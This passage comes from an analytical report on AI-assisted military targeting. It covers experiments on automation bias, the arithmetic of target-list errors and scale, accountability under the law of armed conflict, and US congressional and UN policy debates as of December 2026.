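Reviewers also need to know where a recommendation came from. The NZ Herald reports that some Israeli intelligence officers had long worried that machine learning concealed underlying flaws, and that reports to senior leaders did not state how the intelligence was derived. Leaders who do not know whether a claim came from a score or an informant cannot tell which claims to check again.

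Reviewers need independent information even more than they need an explanation. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of bad targets. If their mistakes are unrelated, fewer than one bad target in 100 gets past all three. If they all consult the same outdated image and miss the same things, 20 in 100 get through, and the second and third reviewers add confidence without catching any more errors. Software can make this worse by writing the documents that reviewers read. Military Times reports that the language model in Maven drafts legal justifications for strikes. If a justification were based on a wrong label in the target's file, a lawyer would find the two consistent because one was drafted from the other.

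The last limit is pressure to produce targets. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people ordinarily blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which should incline a doubtful reviewer to reject a target. An army can reverse this if superiors shout at officers who bring too few targets and nobody counts the mistaken ones, because approval is then safer for the officer.

### Experiments with civilians

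*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people give up their own judgement for a machine's, using simulated drone missions with 135 students in a laboratory and 423 adults online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had said it could make mistakes, but participants didn't know that its advice was random.

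When the robot disagreed, the students changed their answers 58% of the time and the online participants 67%. Accuracy in those rounds fell from 72% to 54% among the students and from 65% to 41% online. Since the robot disagreed in only half the rounds, the loss over a whole mission was about half as large. A machine that gave its verdict in a text box changed 65% of answers, which suggests that appearance hardly mattered. Participants were somewhat less willing to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round.

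These people were not necessarily careless. They could not look at the symbol again, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who believes that can reasonably change an uncertain answer, but they had no evidence that the robot was accurate, and their mistake was to believe it anyway. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military identification and recommend testing people with relevant expertise.

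Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst. Participants changed their initial answers 23% of the time.

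Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI changed their answers after its advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to trust a tool before they can see its limits. The evidence for the drop to 16% is limited, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. These percentages also measure reliance rather than error, because some people changed wrong answers to right ones.

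### How well civilians stand in for trained crews

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%.

These figures are much lower than Holbrook's, but the two sets have different denominators. Holbrook and colleagues counted only the rounds in which the robot disagreed. The cadets' 3.9% is a share of 516 trials, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice that 236 cadets would have faced, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI was right or agreed with them. A rough correction assumes that half the advice was wrong and that people's first answers were as accurate as during practice,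 which was 77% for cadets and 52% for civilians. On those assumptions, when the AI wrongly contradicted a correct answer, cadets gave way about 10% of the time and civilians about 35%.

The same problem affects the finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. A participant who was already right and kept their answer after the AI agreed would apparently count as rejecting its advice, so the figure probably overstates distrust.

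The cadets were also better at the task, but they followed wrong advice less often even after the researchers allowed for this. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested. This is sensible, but it would not have protected Lavender's users, whose army had told them the system was 90% accurate. Kahn and colleagues note that a procedure that makes staff rely too heavily on software can cause errors even if no individual is biased. Their experiment also could not test whether people overlook a problem because no alert appears, the error officials describe at Minab.

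Other military experiments found even less deference. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky and two colleagues, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. The abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports that participants distrusted the software, especially when a strike would cause many civilian casualties. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, but that this difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. He found no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study.

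The result seriously challenges the common assumption that soldiers will accept whatever a computer recommends. But it compares trust in software with trust in human analysts, and people can trust both too much. Detailed explanations made the software more persuasive, which helps only when the software is right. People may not even read such explanations closely. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found that many participants in an online study spent little time on the explanations they received.

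Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers in Australia clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them to decide whether to shoot (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Some clips had correct or incorrect labels imitating those of computer vision software. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect, but with 972 decisions spread over 24 scenarios, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

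The trainees in the Australian study may have ignored the labels because they could see the stranger for themselves. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) limits its conclusion to simple situations in which people trust their own eyes. The trainees also knew that the labels might be wrong, but that is a weaker explanation because a warning is not always enough. In a classification experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants made errors on 35% of the samples for which the AI gave wrong advice, and on 32% if they had been warned about its mistakes. People without AI got only 4% of the same samples wrong.

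Wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct. When later ones were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

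Civilian experiments therefore probably overstate how often a trained crew would accept wrong advice on a familiar task it can check. They may not overstate it for an officer who receives a name and a score and has nothing to look at. Real use also differs from a short test in ways that could increase deference:

- Months of mostly correct output make people less watchful. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.
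- Many experiments ask for the participant's own answer first. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, cites preliminary evidence that this reduces reliance on wrong advice. Lavender's users started from the machine's answer.
- Crews get tired. In an undersea detection task, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that fatigue increased participants' confidence in false alarms.

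Mistakes in a laboratory also harm nobody, and participants might be more careful if they did.

### Errors people make without the software

Defenders of targeting software can point out that people clearly make the same mistakes without it. The car in Kabul and the Chinese embassy in Belgrade were chosen by people without a classifier. Holbrook's participants were wrong in 28% to 35% of rounds before the robot gave any advice. In one set of clips in the Australian experiment, what the stranger carried mattered far more than the labels. Taken at face value, the published coefficients for the sharper footage imply that trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when he had a rifle, but that when he had a camera they shot him about 71% of the time, though he was no threat.

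Kahn and colleagues add the case of the Vincennes, writing that Aegis correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The official investigation, described earlier, makes the weaker claim that Aegis had correct data on the aircraft's climb. On either account, the crew would have done better to rely on the system's information.

Good advice can prevent such errors. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, found that accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the advice would improve overall accuracy unless it was wrong in more than about three-quarters of cases. But this calculation gives every error equal weight. A system that finds many more militants but also adds a few families to the target list could raise overall accuracy while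 causing more civilian deaths.

### What a fair comparison would need

To find out whether automation raises or lowers the error rate, researchers would have to compare decisions with and without it on similar targets, under the same rules and with the same time available. Ideally, they would choose at random which cases got the software. Investigators who did not know which method had produced each decision would then establish what the target really was. The researchers would also have to count the real targets each method missed, since a team can avoid false positives by approving almost nothing.

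No public dataset shows how many civilians have been harmed because AI helped choose the wrong target. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports on an investigation of 884 air operations between 2007 and May 2025 that killed or wounded at least 3,336 civilians, almost four per operation. Its figures do not separate civilians targeted by mistake from bystanders, or strikes that used AI from those that did not. After the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the US military admitted that it cannot always tell whether a strike used AI.

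Armed forces could run much of the test without attacking anyone. They could give trained analysts old files on places and people whose true status later became known, and let half of the analysts use the software. The test would have to be large. Each group would need about 430 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 5%, and about 3,200 for a fall from 10% to 8%. Old files would not reproduce the pressure of war, but the test would at least show whether the software helps under good conditions.

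### Why scale matters even at an equal rate

Even a favourable result would not show how many people the software endangers, because the software also changes the number of attacks. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares human analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If 10% of each list were wrong, the analysts would make 10 mistakes and the system 1,825. Halving the system's error rate would still leave more than 900 mistakes. The system could be wrong only about once in 1,800 targets if it were to make no more mistakes than the analysts.

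Shereshevsky is concerned about the scale of attacks even if every target is lawful. The law permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require an army to attack all of them, and until recently no army could find them all. He and Yuval Shany argue that removing this practical limit could lead to far more destruction without any formal breach of the law. He leaves open whether an army in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software. The army might find fewer targets, or it might bomb as much as its staff could manage, with worse information.

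Software also repeats its mistakes. Analysts will misjudge different people for different reasons, and a colleague may notice. But a classifier trained to treat rescue workers as militants will make the same error with each one it encounters, possibly thousands of times before anyone checks. One correction can also remove the error everywhere, as tighter missile criteria might have done in every Patriot battery in Iraq. However, somebody has to find the error first, which is hard for an army that does not record whom its strikes killed.

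## The lessons that lawyers, militaries and researchers draw

Most people who argue about automated targeting accept that it makes mistakes. They disagree mainly about whether to prevent them through the design of the weapon, the commander's decision to use it, or the records behind the target. A rule that might have saved the people at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would not have protected the pupils in Minab.

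### Banning some autonomous weapons

The ICRC wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people directly or behave unpredictably, and restricting the rest. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), it repeated this demand on 21 November 2026, after states meeting in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch and the coalition Stop Killer Robots also campaign for binding rules.

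Their case is partly ethical. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, objects to "life-and-death decisions determined by programming", as quoted in *Banner Brief*, a Banner and Backbone newsletter that summarised coverage of the talks. Her objection would apply even if the software never made an error. The case is also practical, because the ICRC doubts that an autonomous weapon can tell surrendering or wounded soldiers from those still fighting. Nasu has the same worry about the Kargu-2.

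A ban on targeting people would cover a Kargu-2 set to target soldiers, but it might not cover the Molniya at Zaporizhzhia, whose software was probably looking for propane tanks. Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed that weapons aimed at objects attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where there are no civilians, and either condition would rule out a petrol station in a city.

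Critics reply that a treaty means little if the main arms producers stay out. In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch points out that other states concluded the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions despite objections from major military powers. A ban on autonomous weapons could be harder to verify, however, because inspectors can recognize a landmine but may not be able to tell an autonomous drone from a piloted one. The two may differ only in their software, which the owner can change overnight.

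Such a treaty would also leave out Lavender, Maven and the model that estimated how many people were in a house in Gaza, because people approved the attacks that used them. A Just Security article on bills before Congress similarly notes that autonomous weapons are only one category of military AI that may affect civilians.

### Enforcing the existing law

The United States holds that existing law is enough. On 4 November 2026 it proposed that the UN's expert group work for five more years towards a non-binding text, according to Banner and Backbone. The best argument for this position is that existing law covers more than the proposed treaty would. The duties to distinguish, verify and take precautions bind anyone who plans an attack, whether they use a drone, a classifier or a paper list. A ban on a technology could also rule out a weapon that would harm fewer people than the alternative,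 a possibility Nasu raised when he compared the Kargu-2 with shelling.

For this to work, armed forces must test their systems properly and commanders must answer for the results. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, requires testing and calls for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. Its definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions. Maven's models lacked this kind of robustness when they had to find tanks in snow.

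For a report published in October 2026, the Government Accountability Office surveyed ten officials, each working on one of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations. Four said their projects' requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The division that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but the officials were describing their own work and had little reason to exaggerate its problems.

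Test results can also go out of date. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* explains that developers can test a fixed model against known scenarios, but a system that keeps learning after deployment may stop behaving as it did in the test. An enemy could also feed it misleading data. No public evidence suggests that any system in the cases described here changed in this way.

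It is harder to tell whether commanders are held accountable for mistakes. The Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the law of war in the Kabul strike. The Pentagon has not released its findings on Minab, so the public cannot tell whether anyone was held accountable for the deaths at the school.

### Automating the checks

Some targeting experts think the lesson of Minab is to automate more, provided that the software looks for reasons not to attack. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the Los Angeles Times' reporting, describes software that would compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person for review. The article adds that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the official target database.

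Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. If he is right, the military has too few experts to solve the problem quickly by assigning more of them.

The arithmetic that makes a list of suspected fighters unreliable also applies here, but the errors do much less harm. Suppose an agency has 10,000 old records of military sites, and 100 of the sites (1%) are now civilian. A program flags 90 of those 100 and also flags 5% of the others, or 495. Only about 15% of its alerts are correct, but a false alarm hurts nobody and takes an analyst perhaps half an hour to check. One analyst could check all 585 alerts in a little over seven weeks, and ten could do it in less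 than a week.

The program would still miss ten civilian sites. If staff treated the lack of an alert as clearance, as some reportedly did at Central Command, they might attack those sites with more confidence than before. Public maps can also be wrong, and an enemy could label a barracks as a clinic. The program could therefore help staff decide where to look first, but they would still have to check the remaining sites before attacking them.

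### When a score can count as verification

No treaty specifies whether a computer's score can satisfy the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The purpose of the duty gives some guidance. Verifying a target means checking it against further information, so the score that put a man on a list cannot also verify that he belongs there.

The invented list from the beginning shows how much additional information can help. Of its 58,500 names, 9,000 (15%) belonged to fighters. Suppose reviewers consult a second source that correctly identifies 90% of the fighters and wrongly identifies 5% of the civilians as fighters.

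| Check | Fighters left | Civilians left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| Second source, with independent errors | 8,100 | 2,475 | 77% |
| Third source of the same quality | 7,290 | 124 | 98% |
| The same data in a new format | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |

In the last row every name has passed two checks, but the list is no better than before.

A score can help verify a target identified by another source. If an informant names a man, and a classifier that uses none of the informant's information also rates him highly, the score is further evidence. How much it adds depends on the classifier's precision in that population, the age of its data and how closely its features track whatever makes a person a lawful target.

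How much verification is feasible also depends on time. When a missile is approaching, a crew may only be able to check for a radar match. The duty to verify then falls mainly on the people who set the matching criteria beforehand, and the British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that Patriot's criteria were far too broad. There is usually time for more checks when the target is a school building or a man asleep at home. If a further check would catch many errors with little military disadvantage, a commander cannot rely on the score instead.

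### What the presumption requires of a threshold

The rule that a person of doubtful status counts as a civilian protects each person individually, whereas precision is an average over a whole list. Suppose 10,000 people score above 80, and 90% of them are fighters. The share is 97% among the 8,000 who scored at least 90, but only 62% among the other 2,000. An officer who cites the 90% figure to justify attacking a man with a score of 82 is relying on an average that mostly reflects people with higher scores. Without other evidence, the chance that this man is a civilian is about 38%. Raising the threshold to 90 would remove 760 of the 1,000 wrong names, but it would also remove 14% of the fighters on the list.

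Lawyers disagree about how much doubt the presumption of civilian status tolerates. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether an attacker with the available information could reasonably believe that the target was a combatant. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that the presumption applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information. Neither test sets a percentage, but a 38% chance of killing a civilian by mistake seems substantial.

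One argument for a numerical threshold is that human analysts also act on uncertain beliefs and seldom say how uncertain they are, whereas a recorded number gives an investigator something to examine. But the reason for choosing that number matters too. According to B., the Israeli army lowered its threshold on days when it ran short of targets. Military need can affect how long an officer is able to spend on a check, but it doesn't affect whether a particular man is a civilian. A shortage of targets is therefore no reason to accept more doubt about him.

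### Who answers when several things fail

At Minab, an analyst's remark never reached the official database, some staff expected Maven to warn them about old intelligence, and commanders reportedly went ahead despite general warnings. Perhaps none of these failures alone would have destroyed the school.

The state's responsibility is the simplest to establish. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and customary law contains a similar rule. Neither rule requires an officer to be found guilty first. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

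Criminal responsibility is much narrower. The tribunal in the Galić case accepted that recklessness could be enough for the war crime of attacking civilians, but ordinary carelessness is not enough. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. An analyst who forgot to correct a record would not be guilty under either standard. Commanders can also be liable for crimes they should have known their subordinates were committing, but only if a subordinate committed a crime, and software cannot commit one. If several people are each a little careless, many civilians can therefore die without anyone having committed a crime. Human Rights Watch warns that autonomous weapons could create gaps of this kind.

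Measuring a system's errors narrows the gap. A commander who knows that one name in ten is wrong, and orders attacks without checking, has accepted a known risk and comes close to recklessness. The UN mission reasoned similarly in its finding on Minab. But this also gives armed forces a reason not to measure errors. Courts and military lawyers could remove that incentive by treating the use of an untested system as a failure to verify.

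Companies are harder to hold liable. Palantir maintains that it is not responsible for the data in Maven. Since *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988, American courts have protected military contractors from liability when their equipment met precise government specifications and they warned the government of dangers they knew about. The warning requirement could matter if a company knew that officers were relying on a check its software did not perform.

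### Practical safeguards

Several practical measures would address particular failures. The ICRC and members of Congress have proposed some of them, and others can be inferred from the errors.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | What it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Report precision for the population actually searched, at the current threshold | Tiny percentages in SKYNET, an old sample result for Lavender | Errors in the labels used for the test |
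| Date every record and set a time limit for its use | The school at Minab, phones that changed hands in Gaza | Records that were wrong from the start |
| Require a second, independent source | The car in Kabul, men with reused phones in Gaza | Errors when there are only seconds to decide |
| Set a minimum review time | Approvals in 20 seconds | Reviewers looking longer at the same wrong data |
| Keep logs that investigators can open | Uncertainty about Maven's part at Barisha and the drones in Libya | The first mistake |
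| Limit the area and duration of an autonomous attack | A drone wandering to an unforeseen target | Operators choosing a petrol station |

A minimum review time would require a manageable amount of work. At 30 minutes each, reviewing the 1,000 targets that US forces struck on the first day in Iran would have taken 500 hours, or ten hours for each of 50 reviewers. The rule would also slow the growth of target lists, which would help address Shereshevsky's concern about scale.

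Limiting a weapon's flight time greatly reduces the area it can reach. A Kargu cruising at 20 metres a second can be anywhere within 6 km of its release point after five minutes, an area of about 113 square km. After one minute, the area is 4.5 square km. Cutting the time by four-fifths reduces the area by 96%, so a commander has far fewer streets to check for civilians.

Logs are hard to keep for drones that fly without a radio link, because the explosion may destroy the onboard record. The unit could still save the settings before launch, including the target type, the threshold and the permitted area. Such a record would have settled much of the argument about Libya if the unit had given it to the UN.

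### The rules in December 2026

Most of the rules and proposals under discussion concern weapons, although people approved the attacks in most of the cases.

| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Autonomous weapons | Decision-support systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | In force | Yes | Yes |
| US Directive 3000.09 | 2023 version apparently still in force | Yes | No |
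| US joint targeting doctrine | Revised in April, not public | Yes | Yes |
| House committee's defence bill | Congress has not agreed on a final bill | Yes | Yes, for planning and target selection |
| Senate committee's defence bill | Congress has not agreed on a final bill | Yes | Unclear |
| HALO Act | Not law | Yes | Apparently, for records of target selection |
| UN weapons convention | Two years of further work | Yes | No |

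NSPM-11 required the Department of Defense directive to be updated by 3 September and reviewed every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update.

Officials and lawmakers had called for changes to the directive for different reasons. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* describes a Senate hearing in May at which Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, agreed that it "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran. He gave the examples of hunting for mines and intercepting missiles, where the main problem is speed.

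Others feared that a quick revision of the directive might remove safeguards. Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, objected that the directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The 2026 defence act does require the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive to the defence committees, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

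The revised targeting doctrine applies to decision-support systems because it sets out how US forces choose targets. NDTV reports that the doctrine foresees a possible need for "completely autonomous systems" and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions, but does not provide them.

Suppliers have tried to add their own limits. Anthropic, whose Claude model is used in Maven, sought assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Hegseth insisted the Pentagon be free to use the technology in any way it considered lawful, and that Anthropic sued after the administration took action against it. NSPM-11 now calls for contract terms or other means to stop suppliers from disabling AI systems that the military depends on.

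### Measures in Congress

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body, held the hearing it had announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. The commission can draw attention to a problem but cannot advance a bill. A week after the hearing, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that putting adoption ahead of governance may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations, according to Briseño (2026) in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*.

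Any binding change is most likely to come through the annual defence bill. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called a "big change". The directive would then cover software that ranks targets for people to approve. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the full House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, and that the bill includes a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting AI incidents.

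The Senate committee's version is more general. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Writing the first phrase into law would stop the Pentagon from deleting it, but officers would still have to decide what it means, and a commander who spends 20 seconds on each name could claim to comply.

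Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill in July, citing the Iran war and the level of spending. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill and defence spending together, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The House and Senate had not agreed on a final text by early December.

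Several Democrats have proposed stricter bills. Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act would give a human commander the final say over autonomous weapons, require detailed records of how the military selected its targets, and protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would prohibit most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Bills that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse, but their sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

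### The UN talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 member states, which decide by consensus. After more than ten years of discussing autonomous weapons, they held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The month before the conference, 163 states had supported a call in the General Assembly's First Committee to negotiate an instrument.

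The conference's chair had proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. Some states rejected the word "negotiate", so under the final mandate the expert group is to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over the same period and recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument remained open, according to A News. But any member can block such an instrument in 2028, and the mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons.

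The Greek outlet InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. Governments concluded the landmine and cluster munitions treaties this way. Such talks would let supporters agree on strict rules without Russian or American consent, but the rules would bind only the countries that joined. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would also leave decision-support systems to existing law and national policy.
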